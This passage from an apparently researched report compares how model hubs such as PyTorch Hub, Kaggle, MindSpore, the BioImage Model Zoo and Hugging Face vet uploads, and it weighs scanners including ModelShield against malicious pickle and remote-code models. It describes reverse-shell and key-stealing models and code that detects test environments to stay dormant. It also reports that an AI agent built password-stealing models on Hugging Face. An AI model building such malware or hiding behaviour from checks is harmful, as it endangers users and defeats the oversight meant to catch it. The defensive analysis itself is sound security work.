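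The function downloaded the model only if an option named `do_smoke_test` was on. It then tried to read the archive as a SavedModel, TensorFlow's own format. According to comments in the code, this option was only for checking individual files, presumably because downloading the whole catalogue would have taken too long. The maintainers may well have used it for new submissions, then. A model that passed had a working link and a readable file. There is no mention in the comments of giving the model a test input or searching it for malicious content.

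A readable SavedModel can still do harm. The format stores the model's weights with a graph of the operations that TensorFlow will run. Digregorio and colleagues cite research by Zhu and colleagues in which TensorFlow's functions gave a model access to files and the network while it ran. They add that TensorFlow's developers describe loading untrusted SavedModels as insecure.

Each version of a model had a separate page, named `1.md`, `2.md` and so on. To publish version 2, the contributor had to send another pull request and get it approved. When someone edited an existing page without changing `asset-path`, for instance to correct the description, the validator did not check the link.

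That shortcut would have mattered more if users had downloaded models from the contributors' own servers, where a contributor could replace the archive without changing its address. TensorFlow Hub seems to have kept its own copies. The guide describes `asset-path` as the location of the files to upload, and Digregorio and colleagues list the hub among those that host models centrally. If a contributor replaced the original archive a month after approval, users of the hub's address would still have received the old copy. A contributor could perhaps have replaced the archive between the review and the copying, but would have had much less time to do it.

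TensorFlow's loader, like PyTorch's, could load unapproved models. Its *hub.resolve* function accepts a folder on the user's computer, a cloud storage address or the web address of any suitable archive. A developer could therefore put a model on a private website and give people a working command to load it without writing a documentation page.

### The move to Kaggle Models

In November 2023, TensorFlow Hub's links began to lead to Kaggle Models, a hub on Google's data science site Kaggle. TensorFlow announced that existing programs would keep working because the loader would fetch copies of the models from Kaggle. Some models were not moved. TensorFlow's final notice lists 16 whose files could no longer be retrieved by March 2024, including ten from NVIDIA and speech recognition models for German, English and Spanish. Central storage had protected users from having a model replaced without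 their knowledge, but it also meant that a model could disappear when the operator closed the hub.

Kaggle at first required publishers to request early access by email, giving a username, an organisation name and a profile picture. By January 2024, ordinary Kaggle users could publish models with a button on the home page, according to Constellation Research's *Kaggle launches Kaggle Models* (2024). They could use any machine learning library and upload up to 100 gigabytes for each variation of a model. They had to document each variation, but the article does not mention staff approval.

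In 2025, Digregorio and colleagues found no public documentation that Kaggle runs malware or pickle scans on users' models. Kaggle may run unannounced scans, but users cannot count on them. The main protection the researchers identified is Kaggle's notebooks, which run code in isolation on the company's servers. Notebooks are a sensible place to try an unfamiliar model, but they don't protect someone who downloads the model to a laptop.

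Kaggle, TensorFlow Hub's successor, is therefore closer to an open hub than a gated one. Models moved from TensorFlow Hub had passed its review, but newer models listed beside them may not have been reviewed. Someone who trusted TensorFlow Hub and followed an old link to Kaggle might not notice the difference.

### MindSpore Hub's digest rule

MindSpore is a machine learning library from the Chinese company Huawei. According to its hub's submission guide, contributors put the weights on a server that the maintainers can access and add a Python file, `mindspore_hub_conf.py`, to their own code repository. They then write a Markdown page, check its format with a script and send it as a pull request. As on PyTorch Hub, an accepted model appears on the website within 24 hours.

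MindSpore's page adds a field called `asset-sha256`, next to the address of the weights, where the contributor must enter the file's SHA-256 digest. The guide for version 0.7 of MindSpore's library already had this rule, so it is not a response to recent attacks.

The digest on the approved page lets users detect a replaced weights file. To offer improved weights under the same entry, a contributor has to send the maintainers a new digest. The 64-character digest doesn't show what changed, but it alerts the maintainers to the change, so they can ask about it.

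A matching digest does not show that the original file was safe. MindSpore's digest also covers only the weights, so the contributor can still make malicious changes to `mindspore_hub_conf.py` and the rest of the model's code without changing the digest.

The submission guide explains how to compute the digest, but not whether the hub's software compares it with the downloaded file. A user can check the file by running a SHA-256 tool on it and comparing the result with the digest on the page.

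### Can the model change after approval?

The three hubs give different answers to this question, and the answer can differ between a model's weights and its code.

| Hub | What the page identifies | Can the weights change? | Can the code change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Hub | A GitHub repository, sometimes with a branch or tag | Yes, without the maintainers' approval | Yes, without the maintainers' approval |
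| TensorFlow Hub, before the move to Kaggle | An archive, which the hub apparently copied | Not in the hub's copy | Not in the hub's copy, which includes the graph |
| MindSpore Hub | A weights file and its digest | Yes, but the digest will no longer match | Yes, and the digest will still match |

TensorFlow Hub gave the strongest guarantee here, but its maintainers had to store every model to provide it. MindSpore's rule requires almost no effort and detects changes to the weights, but it doesn't cover the code, where an attack is easier to hide. The rule could cover both if the documentation page also gave the code repository's commit identifier.

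PyTorch Hub gives no such guarantee, and its cache can hide changes. The loader keeps using the first copy a user downloaded until the user deletes it or sets `force_reload=True`. Two colleagues who type the same command may therefore run different code if one of them first used the model a year earlier.

PyTorch users can protect themselves by pinning, but the loader makes this harder than it should be. A tag is safer than a branch, though the owner can move a tag too. A commit identifier would be safest, but the loader normally accepts one only if it belongs to the newest commit on a branch or to a tagged commit. If a user pins the newest commit in `anna/cats` and Anna then adds another, the same command will fail on a new computer unless she has tagged the old commit.

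The user can get around this with `skip_validation=True`, which turns off the check that the commit belongs to Anna's repository. The check matters because GitHub can deliver a commit from somebody else's copy of a repository under the original owner's name. Anyone who turns it off is safer taking the full commit identifier from Anna's own page than from a third party's instructions.

Pinning a commit keeps the code from changing, but the code may still download weights from a URL where the file can change. Anna can guard against this by putting the weights file's full 64-character digest in its name and turning on `check_hash` in her code. The user's pinned copy will then reject any download with a different digest.

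## The BioImage Model Zoo, where the model is also run before approval

The BioImage Model Zoo, a gated hub for models that analyse microscope images, requires every submitter to supply the result the model should produce on a sample image. Before a reviewer approves the model, the hub's software runs it on that image and compares the output with the expected result. PyTorch Hub's automated test runs the sample code on a new page, but it has no expected result to compare with the output.

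According to *A menagerie of deep-learning models*, from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), the hub began as a collaboration between Anna Kreshuk of EMBL, Florian Jug of Human Technopole in Milan and Wei Ouyang of KTH in Stockholm. AI4Life, an EU-funded project, developed it further from 2022 to 2025. Most of its users are biologists who load models from inside image analysis programs such as Fiji or ilastik, without writing code. Many of them probably couldn't inspect a model's code, so they depend heavily on the hub's checks.

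### What a submission contains

A submission is a zip file. The Galaxy Project training course *Contribute to the BioImage.IO models* lists its contents: the trained model, an example input image, the output for that image, a cover picture and a description file.

Each model's description file serves as its record. *BioImage Model Zoo* (Ouyang, Beuttenmueller and colleagues, 2022) explains that this file must name the authors and a licence and give the technical details that other programs need to run the model. These include an interface specification, which gives the shape of the input and output arrays and identifies which axis is height, width or colour channel. The file also lists any processing before or after the model runs, such as rescaling the brightness.

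The hub accepts weights in several formats. One is PyTorch's "state dictionary", which holds the weights but not the network's structure, so the submitter also supplies remote code to build the network.

The example images are arrays saved with NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. Such files can contain pickled objects, but the hub's library does not open these by default, according to its manual page, *bioimageio.core*.

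### The review, step by step

In 2022 submitters uploaded their models to Zenodo, a public archive for research files. For each new model, a script then opened a pull request in the hub's GitHub repository, where the review took place.

The review starts with automated format validation of the description file, much like TensorFlow Hub's.

Next, the software runs the model. *Get started*, a guide to the hub's testing tool, shows the report for a real model nicknamed affable-shark. The model's weights come in two formats, and the tool tests both. It loads the weights, runs the model on the sample image and compares each number in the output with the expected one. Different computers round numbers slightly differently, so the tool allows small deviations, with tolerances of 0.001. One pair of values in the report, 0.000073491196 and 0.000073491268, first differs at the sixth significant digit.

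The tool then runs each format six more times, with one or two images at a time and at three sizes. It has no expected outputs for these runs, so they test whether the model accepts the sizes the record declares, but not whether the results are right. Affable-shark passed all the checks in about a minute.

According to *Compatibility with bioimage.io resources*, the hub tests models in a generic Python environment and in a dedicated one, which helps distinguish a broken model from one that only needs an older version of PyTorch. Ouyang and colleagues add that the hub retests models it has already accepted, for instance when its own software changes. A model that worked at approval can stop working later because the libraries it depends on have changed.

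A person makes the final decision. *Manage new model contributions* (2022), a guide for the hub's reviewers, gave them this checklist:

| Item on the checklist | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| The model has passed the "static" test, which is format validation | Record |
| The model has passed the "dynamic" test, which is the run | Artefact |
| The tags are complete and describe the model | Record |
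| The name is "intuitive and descriptive" | Record |
| The record names the authors | Record |
| The documentation covers the training, the training data, how to use the model and how to validate its results | Record |

At least one member of the hub's admin team also had to approve the model. Only one item on the reviewer's checklist concerned the model itself, and for that item the reviewer just confirmed that the automated run had succeeded. The other items covered the model's record, which is the kind of review AI-Builder's staff do. Reviewers could read the Python code, but the checklist did not require it.

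If the reviewer found a fault that needed new files, they marked the version as "blocked" and the contributor uploaded a new one, which went through the same steps. Zenodo gives each version its own permanent identifier, so an approval applied only to that version.

Ouyang and colleagues write that "community partners", mostly the groups behind compatible software, could add material without manual approval. Models still had to come through Zenodo, so this exemption seems to have mattered mainly for datasets, applications and notebooks (documents that combine text with runnable code).

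### The new website and its drafts

The hub has since rebuilt its website. AI4Life's *Release of the New BioImage Model Zoo Website* describes an uploader that tests a model immediately, so contributors learn about a broken file while still working on the submission. Reviewers can edit the record, discuss it and approve the model in a shared interface. The hub now stores the files itself, on servers at EMBL's bioinformatics institute, and keeps a backup on Zenodo.

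These changes make the review faster, and may well make it more thorough if reviewers spend less time tracking down missing files. The announcement does not list a malware scan among the new features.

The new system also lets anyone stage a draft, possibly without any review, and the hub's library will load it if the user adds `/draft` to the model's name. The library's manual page calls this a "potential security risk" and explains how to turn it off, but loading drafts is on by default. Unlike on PyTorch Hub, though, the user has to type the extra word.

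### What a matching output proves

Reproducing affable-shark's one declared result rules out many ordinary failures, such as a missing file, a wrong axis order or a forgotten processing step. This is very useful to a biologist who can't debug Python.

Passing this test run is only weak evidence that the model works well, because the submitter supplies both the image and the expected output, and can produce that output by running the model on the image. A model that mistakes specks of dust for cell nuclei will pass if it marks the same specks again during the test.

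A sound model can also fail on images that differ from its training data. Ouyang and colleagues describe a model on their hub that finds the boundaries between cells in thale cress, a small plant common in laboratories. Its developers had trained it on images of ovules, the parts that become seeds. Its predictions on leaves of the same plant were very noisy, and the team had to correct some of them by hand and fine-tune the model on the results. Testing the original model on its own sample image would not have revealed the problem. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee a network's performance on unseen data, and they rely on contributors to recommend suitable ways to validate each model.

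The comparison covers only the output, so it doesn't detect malicious code either. Even monitoring the run might not help, because malicious code could check whether it was being tested and do nothing until it reached a user's computer. Automated testing services commonly set an environment variable named `CI`, and the hub's own library reads it to check whether it is running in such a test.

A backdoor would probably also survive, since the submitter chooses the sample image and would hardly choose one that triggers it.

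Evidence of a model's quality has to come from images and answers that the submitter did not choose. AI4Life (2025) introduced a separate Model Evaluation Platform for this. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, developers can use it to run models already listed in the zoo on reference data from the BioImage Archive, a public collection of microscope images. The platform scores the results and publishes leaderboards. These scores are much better evidence than a matching output, but developers seek them after a model is listed, so the zoo can include models that have no score.

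### Where the test runs

A hub that runs strangers' models risks running malicious code, which AI-Builder's operators avoid. In 2022 the BioImage Model Zoo used GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs, normally on temporary machines that belong to GitHub. A malicious model could have stolen little from such a machine unless the job also held passwords for the hub's other systems.

The website's test runs now use BioEngine, which the hub's developers built. Visitors can click a button to try a model on a public BioEngine server, according to aicell-lab's *BioEngine Worker*. The instant tests during upload probably run on BioEngine too, before any person has looked at the model.

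*Documentation on BioEngine application development* (Ouyang, 2024) describes how BioEngine provides some protection by running its components in containers and keeping users' data in separate workspaces. BioEngine also lets several users and models share graphics processors, which saves money but puts strangers' models on the same hardware. Neither document explains what a hostile model could reach from inside its container. If the isolation failed, the model might read other visitors' images or use the hub's processors for its author's purposes.

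Contributors now have to log in, so the hub can trace a malicious upload to an account. This does little to deter an attacker who stole the account or created it for the attack.

### Other small hubs, and the problem of volume

Some specialist hubs put more human effort into reviewing each model. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), a philanthropic organisation, runs a platform for biology models. In *Submit your model to the platform*, CZI asks for a preprint or publication, a model card, a permissive licence and a step-by-step guide to running the model. Staff first check that the submission is complete and within the platform's scope, then review the model and its documents for clarity and accuracy.

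CZI's staff also consider each model for their own benchmarks and send the first results to its developer for comment. A benchmarked model therefore has a performance score that did not come from its author, though CZI accepts some models without such a score. CZI reserves the right to do additional security testing but does not commit to it. It promises a decision within four weeks and says the whole process can take six.

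Staff at MHub, a collection of models for medical images, also review submissions. According to MHub's *Contributing a model*, the contributor puts the code, metadata and configuration files in a pull request, so the reviewers can read the code.

Not every small, specialised hub reviews models strictly. *Open and reusable deep learning for pathology with WSInfer and QuPath* (2023) describes a hub for models that analyse tissue images, where the contributor's pull request adds only the model's location to a list. The files stay in a Hugging Face repository that the contributor controls, so the contributor can change them after approval, as on PyTorch Hub.

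These hubs can review models carefully because they receive few of them. The BioImage Model Zoo had 122 models by August 2025, according to CORDIS's *Artificial Intelligence for Image Data Analysis in the Life Sciences*. Even if all of them had arrived during AI4Life's three years, that would be fewer than four a month. Siddiq and colleagues counted only 16 repositories on OpenMMLab, a hub for computer vision.

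Hugging Face has grown by an average of nearly 2,000 models a day since 2022. If reviewing each new model took one hour, the company would need about 400 full-time reviewers to keep up, and they would need to know about fields as different as speech recognition and protein design. If each model waited four weeks, the maximum at CZI, more than 50,000 models would be in the queue at any moment.

The automated run would be easier to scale, since a test like affable-shark's takes a minute of computing time. But it works at the BioImage Model Zoo because nearly all the models take an image and return an array, and every submitter has to provide a sample and describe it in the same format. An open hub accepts models of every kind, many without a sample input or expected output. The largest language models also need several expensive processors just to load.

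A large hub could instead reserve human review for models that many people use. If each review took an hour, six people could review a year's worth of the popular new repositories that Qin and colleagues counted. But review would start only after a model had become popular, so its first users would still get an unreviewed model.

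## Hugging Face publishes first and scans files afterwards

Anyone with a Hugging Face account can upload a model and make it public immediately. Nobody at the company approves the model first, and the automated scans begin only after the files are uploaded.

Hugging Face was still publishing files before scanning them at the end of November 2026. According to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, the security company JFrog found 175 accounts that had put up 3,501 Spaces, the small web applications that Hugging Face hosts alongside models. These Spaces led visitors to password-stealing software disguised as tools for the game Roblox, and Hugging Face disabled the Spaces after JFrog reported them. A Space can use any container image its author chooses. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) found 27 applications on Hugging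 Face and two similar platforms that gave an attacker hidden access, some for more than a year.

Hugging Face enforces its content rules after publication. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the company's policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. In early October 2026 the company took down a model whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber" and whose creator had removed its safeguards. Similar models from the same uploader stayed online, and Hugging Face did not answer questions about the difference. Malware scanners don't help here because such a model endangers other people, not the computer that runs it.

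### The scanners

Every upload or later change creates a commit, which triggers several scans. Siddiq and colleagues list the first five scanners in the table, and VirusTotal announced its partnership with Hugging Face in October 2025.

| Scanner | Files it examines | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | Every file | Traces of known malware |
| PickleScan | Pickle files | Imports of functions that could do harm |
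| TruffleHog | Files in each upload | Passwords and access keys left in by mistake |
| Protect AI's Guardian | Model files | Dangerous code in pickle, Keras and other formats |
| JFrog | Model files | Code, and signs that the code is malicious |
| VirusTotal | Models, datasets and related files | Detections by antivirus programs and other tools |

Hugging Face repeats the scans with each commit, so it examines new versions of a model as well as the first. AI-Builder and PyTorch Hub run no such check when an owner replaces a container image or changes a model's code after approval.

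ClamAV is an open-source antivirus program that Cisco maintains. Hugging Face's page on pickle warns that ClamAV catches many dangerous files but not attacks through pickle. The warning may be out of date, because Cisco has since announced that it will scan every public file on the hub with an updated version of ClamAV adapted to the task.

PickleScan checks pickle files by comparing their imports with lists of safe and unsafe functions. Hugging Face keeps these lists up to date as best it can but does not actively audit Python packages for safety, so a dangerous function can be missing from the unsafe list.

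TruffleHog mainly protects the uploader. If Anna leaves an access key in a public repository, a stranger can use it to enter her accounts. TruffleHog also indirectly protects her users, since the stranger might replace her models.

The outside companies look for a wider range of attacks. Hugging Face says Protect AI's scanner also draws on reports from people who earn rewards for finding flaws. That scanner had checked over 4 million models by 2025, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*. JFrog's scanner works out what code does before flagging it, to reduce false alarms. JFrog, which sells security software and has an interest in the figure, claims this eliminates 96% of the false alarms from the hub's existing scanners. False alarms are a real problem, though, since Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan wrongly flagged about one in four harmless models.

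VirusTotal provides another check, but not always an independent one. VirusTotal (2025) announced that it was adding support for PickleScan and ModelScan, another model scanner, so two warnings about the same file may come from the same tool. In July 2026, Hugging Face's menu of security pages covered the other five scanners but not VirusTotal. Hugging Face was evidently still using it, because the security firm HiddenLayer reported in August that Hugging Face had sent VirusTotal all the files from a group of repositories connected with a break-in at the hub.

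### What a visitor sees

A repository's file list shows a badge beside each scanned file, marked "ok" or "infected". Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that a file with neither badge may be waiting for a scan or being scanned, or its scan may have failed. Visitors can't tell which of these is the case. Scanning can take a few minutes.

For pickle files, the page also lists the imports and highlights any that look suspicious. An experienced programmer will know that `collections.OrderedDict` is an ordinary way to store data and that `exec` is a warning sign, but a biologist or journalist probably won't and has to rely on the highlighting. If VirusTotal detects something, the visitor gets a link to a public report, according to Neowin's *Open-source AI platform taps VirusTotal to ensure safety of downloads*.

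If any file is unsafe, Hugging Face shows visitors a warning and advises the owner to remove the file. Once the owner removes it, the repository appears safe again. But repositories keep a history of changes, so someone who has pinned the older commit can presumably still download the file.

Hugging Face's rules, as of July 2026, describe warnings on flagged files but no block on downloading them. The company keeps a public demonstration repository with an infected file so that people can see the warnings. Hugging Face also does not make users wait for scans to finish, and Siddiq and colleagues point out that someone can run a malicious model before a scanner detects it. The company can disable a whole repository, but in the cases described here it did so after an outside report.

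Some companies do their own blocking. Cloudsmith sells a service that sits between a company's developers and outside hubs, and its *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* includes a rule that rejects any model Hugging Face's scan has not marked as safe, including files still waiting for a scan. The rule is useful mainly because Hugging Face does not block these downloads itself.

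*Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes Hugging Face's warning as "a little tag" and concludes that people who download models have little or no protection. The firm was promoting its own scanner, but its criticism is fair for anyone who never visits the website. Most developers load a model by typing its name into a program, which downloads the files without opening the page where the tag appears.

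### What a verified badge confirms

Some organisations have a "verified" badge on Hugging Face. Siddiq and colleagues explain that it confirms the organisation's identity and does not indicate a security audit. A badge on a university's account, for example, shows that the account belongs to the university, but not whether anyone there has examined a model that a student uploaded.

The badge helps guard against impersonation, such as the fake OpenAI repository in May 2026. It gives no protection if an attacker takes over a genuine account, because the attacker's files appear under the same badge. Siddiq and colleagues warn that users are more willing to set `trust_remote_code=True` for a source they trust, so a verified account is especially valuable to steal.

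### A study of the code that runs during loading

Siddiq and colleagues carried out the first large study of remote code across several hubs. They started with a list of 15 popular hubs and kept the five that were public, let a program collect details of all their repositories, and supported custom code during loading.

The researchers identified custom code by a repository's tags and by file names, such as `hubconf.py` or names beginning with `modeling_`. Only 1.74% of Hugging Face repositories had custom code, but users created 4,898 such repositories in April 2025, up from fewer than 100 a month in late 2022. Meta and Alibaba both released models that April, which other developers then adapted. Nearly two-thirds of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code were for generating text.

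Some Python files in a repository, such as old training scripts or tools that only the author uses, don't run when the model loads. To exclude these, the researchers started with the files that the loader opens first and traced the functions they call, directly or indirectly. Of 128,487 Python files across the five hubs, 67,009 (52%) could run during loading. The researchers treat their results as a lower limit because this kind of trace can miss functions that a program chooses by name while it is running.

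The researchers searched these files with four tools. Bandit looks for coding habits that often cause security problems. Semgrep matches code against patterns of known weaknesses, and CodeQL traces where data goes in a program. YARA, which they ran with 7,657 rules, looks for text and bytes that occur in known malware. The table shows the share of repositories that each tool flagged.

| Hub | Repositories with custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
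|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 7.7% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 31.9% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 6.7% | 15.9% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 75.0% | 12.5% | 0% | 75.0% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 46.2% | 38.5% | 0% | 11.5% |

These figures are a poor guide to which hub is safest. OpenCSG looks much worse than Hugging Face in the Bandit results but much better in the YARA results. Also, 75% of OpenMMLab amounts to only 12 repositories.

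These figures also don't measure how common malware is. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's findings were `assert` statements, which stop a program if some condition is false. Programmers routinely use them to catch mistakes. They make poor security checks because Python can skip them, but they don't harm the person running the program. The most common problem that Bandit rated as severe accounted for only 56 of about 95,000 findings.

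CodeQL's results were even more lopsided, with more than 98% of its alerts on Hugging Face being for a possible "timing attack", in which an attacker learns a secret by measuring how long a program takes to compare it with a guess. Such an attack matters for a website that checks passwords, but much less for a script that builds a neural network on the user's own computer.

Semgrep found more serious weaknesses. About 65% of those it classified on Hugging Face involved opening saved data in an unsafe way, often through pickle, and another 19% involved running text as code. These programs may have been written without any harmful intent, but if an attacker replaces the data file that such a program opens, the attacker's code can run even though the program hasn't changed.

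Bandit also found 3,803 cases on Hugging Face where a model's code downloads other files from the hub unsafely, typically without pinning a version. A user who pins the model itself may therefore still receive different files later.

Of the four, only YARA was designed to find malware, and 83% of its matches on Hugging Face were for a file format used in 3D engineering drawings. The next most common matches, at about 4% each, were for code that might detect whether it is running on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that security researchers often use for tests. Malware checks for virtual machines to avoid being caught, but some ordinary software checks for them too. Siddiq and colleagues call such matches malicious code in their conclusion, but the evidence supports only the description in their results section, where they call them signs of particular files or checks.

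The researchers also tried four file scanners (ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit), which reported nothing in the code that runs during loading. These tools are mainly built for saved model files, so this is weak evidence that the code was free of malware. A repository whose files all have an "ok" badge may therefore contain a program that nobody has analysed in depth.

In November 2026, an account used this gap to publish fake models designed to steal passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises JFrog's research, reports that an AI agent built the models. One had no weights, only code that would run during loading, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

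### How the five hubs compare

Siddiq and colleagues also read the hubs' documentation and, where possible, the code behind them, to find out how each protects its users. Their comparison describes these protections as of October 2025.

| Hub | Check on uploads | Documented malware scan | Warnings to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Automated scans | Yes, with several scanners | File badges, and banners about remote code |
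| OpenCSG | None before publication | No | None documented |
| ModelScope | None documented | No | A warning about remote code after the download |
| OpenMMLab | Maintainers review pull requests | No | None documented |
| PyTorch Hub | No automated verification | No | A prompt before loading |

Hugging Face has by far the most extensive automated checks of the five hubs. OpenMMLab relies on human reviewers instead, which is practical because it has only 16 repositories. None of the hubs isolates a model's custom code from the rest of the user's computer when that code runs.

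Even Hugging Face doesn't always show warnings where users need them. Siddiq and colleagues note that the sample code on model cards lacks a warning about `trust_remote_code`. Many users copy that code, and if it already contains the setting, they may turn it on without noticing.

OpenCSG added a feature in 2024 for copying repositories in bulk from other sites. If a model is copied from Hugging Face to a hub without scanners, users there presumably don't see Hugging Face's badges or any later warnings, even though the files are the same.

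### Two malicious models that passed

Malicious files have passed Hugging Face's scanners several times. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two models that contained code for opening a reverse shell, which would have given an attacker control of a victim's computer. The hub's scanner had not marked either one as unsafe.

CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* quotes Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs, who thought the two models looked more like a test of a new method than an active attack. They did not imitate a popular model, as an attacker looking for victims would be expected to do. But they showed that the method worked against the scanner, and someone else might use it in a model with a more convincing name.

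Hugging Face acted only after an outside company, ReversingLabs, found the models and reported them on 20 January 2025. It removed them in less than 24 hours and changed PickleScan to detect the kind of file involved.

According to ReversingLabs, Hugging Face sees three ways to deal with pickle: ban the format, do nothing, or allow it and make it as safe as possible. The company has chosen the third. In a post about its work with the security firm Wiz, Hugging Face cites safetensors as a secure alternative, a programme that pays researchers who report flaws, and its contributions to PickleScan.

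A ban on pickle files would have been very disruptive in early 2025, when Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in nearly half of the popular repositories. It would be easier now that new models mostly use safetensors. Hugging Face could, for instance, refuse new pickle files and keep the old ones. Researchers who still depend on pickle would have to convert their models or publish them elsewhere.

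### Running a model to see what it does

PickleScan and similar tools read a file without running it, so they can only predict what it will do from its contents. Ali and Case built ModelShield, which instead runs each model and monitors its behaviour (*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, 2026).

ModelShield first identifies which of 36 formats a model uses and creates a suitable input, such as a random image or a short text. It then loads the model in a separate process with limits on memory and computing time, and runs it on that input. It runs the model as well as loading it because some malicious code starts only when somebody uses the model.

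ModelShield records the system calls made by the program that loads and runs the model, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, connect to another computer or start a new program. Loading an ordinary model can produce thousands of these calls, mostly from the machine learning library. ModelShield labels each call with the step in loading or running the model that caused it, and keeps the label when the model starts other programs.

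Finally, the tool compares the calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. In one, a program opens and reads a file containing a private key, then connects to an outside address and sends data there. ModelShield generally doesn't raise an alarm just because a program opens a sensitive file, since harmless software does that too. It also compares the amount of data read with the amount sent, to avoid flagging an unrelated read and transfer as theft.

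Ali and Case tested ModelShield and several other tools on a collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files from Kellas and colleagues. They then searched for malicious models among 105,000 that users had uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026. ModelShield found 41, and the last column of the table shows how many of those each tool detected.

| Tool | Malicious test files caught, of 84 | Harmless test files flagged, of 252 | Malicious models detected, of 41 |
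|---|---|---|---|
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 41 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 |

ModelShield flagged no harmless files, but it missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones, far more than PickleScan did. Ali and Case defend this result by noting that 23 of the 37 did nothing harmful when run. Sixteen of those only printed a message, probably because they were demonstrations. One more file was in the wrong category and contained no malicious code.

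The other 13 misses are harder to excuse. Four files were broken or lacked a file they needed. Five needed software that was missing from the test machine, and ModelShield caught them once the researchers had installed it. The remaining four targeted Windows, while ModelShield runs on Linux. The paper's abstract attributes all the misses to files that produced no malicious behaviour. That is true of the test machine, but those last four files could still harm someone who opened them on a Windows laptop.

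ModelShield's perfect score in the last column means little, because the 41 models are the ones it found. To look for models it had missed, Ali and Case ran the other scanners on a sample of 10,000. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models, of which the researchers confirmed only 8 as malicious. ModelShield had caught 5 of the 8. The other 557, nearly 99% of those flagged, were false alarms. The scanners that read files caught more in this sample, but someone had to check hundreds of harmless models to find the few malicious ones.

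Running the model had the clearest advantage when Ali and Case tested published tricks for getting past scanners. ModelShield detected all 29. Of the 25 that involved pickle, PickleScan detected 14 and ModelScan 9. A disguise can change how a file looks to a scanner, but code that steals a private key still has to open the key. But all 25 files tried to read a private key, so the test measured how well ModelShield detects disguised code, not how many kinds of harm it detects.

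### The malware it found

Ali and Case also scanned 30,000 models on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle and found nothing malicious. The 41 malicious models on Hugging Face amount to about one in 2,600. Ali and Case describe two of the 41 as real-world malware, so many of the others may have been experiments.

The first of the two was presented as a version of Qwen2, a Chinese language model. Its weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was only 10 kilobytes and contained a command to open a reverse shell. It had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times when ModelShield found it, and none of the hub's own scanners had flagged it. Hugging Face removed it within two days of the researchers' report. A script that compared the file's size with the expected size of the model would have been enough to raise suspicion.

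The second was disguised as a small set of extra weights for adapting an existing model. It sent details about the user and the computer to outside servers, along with the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys.

The researchers kept ModelShield running until 19 August 2026. It scanned another 224,164 models on Hugging Face and found 105 more malicious ones, again including two that the researchers classed as real-world malware. One imitated MiniLM, a small language model. ModelShield found it within an hour of its upload, by which time it had been downloaded 126 times. The other imitated a Llama model, searched the user's command history for passwords and opened a reverse shell. ModelShield found it after three hours, and Hugging Face disabled it after the researchers reported it.

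Some of the 126 downloads probably came from automated programs that collect or scan new models, since few people would find an unknown repository in its first hour. The number of victims may therefore be lower, but the download count still shows how little time a hub has to act if it publishes a file before checking it.

Other searches have produced much lower rates. Ali and Case cite earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, who found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700. In November 2026 the Russian technology site iXBT reported that a security specialist named Düzgün had examined 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. These searches looked for different things. Düzgün's tool inspects files in GGUF, a format for running language models on personal computers, whereas most of the models Ali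 and Case caught used pickle or a related format. None of the figures is a reliable estimate of all the malware on the hub.

### Whether a hub could wait for the scan

ModelShield took 12.3 seconds to analyse a typical model, and 90% of scans finished within 35.5 seconds. At that speed, one copy can process about 4,856 models a day, more than twice the number Hugging Face has added on an average day since 2022. Ali and Case conclude that a hub could use it on every upload.

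Testing would take longer in practice than Ali and Case measured, because their timing leaves out the download and they limited files to 5 gigabytes, which excludes many large language models. A hub would also have to test each new version of a model. ModelShield can miss code that waits for a certain date or input, so a hub would still need the existing scanners, and Ali and Case recommend using both.

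False alarms would matter much more if Hugging Face blocked flagged files instead of putting a badge on them. PickleScan wrongly flagged 16 of the 252 harmless pickle models in this test, so at that rate the hub would block about one in 16. ModelShield flagged none of the 252, but a tool that wrongly flagged one model in 200 would still have about a 28% chance of getting that result. At 2,000 uploads a day, a one-in-200 error rate would leave 10 developers a day waiting for somebody to correct the mistake.

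Hugging Face's leaders have defended openness more broadly. In July 2026, Hugging Face and Nvidia both signed an open letter that accepted that open models carry risks but asked for targeted safeguards instead of broad restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*. Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promises that Hugging Face will remain an open platform for models from every developer, and argues that open models let small companies, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training every model from scratch.

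They also argue that openness improves security. In Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*, Huang says defenders can share information and outnumber attackers. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, adds that the company used an open model to respond to the break-in earlier that year.

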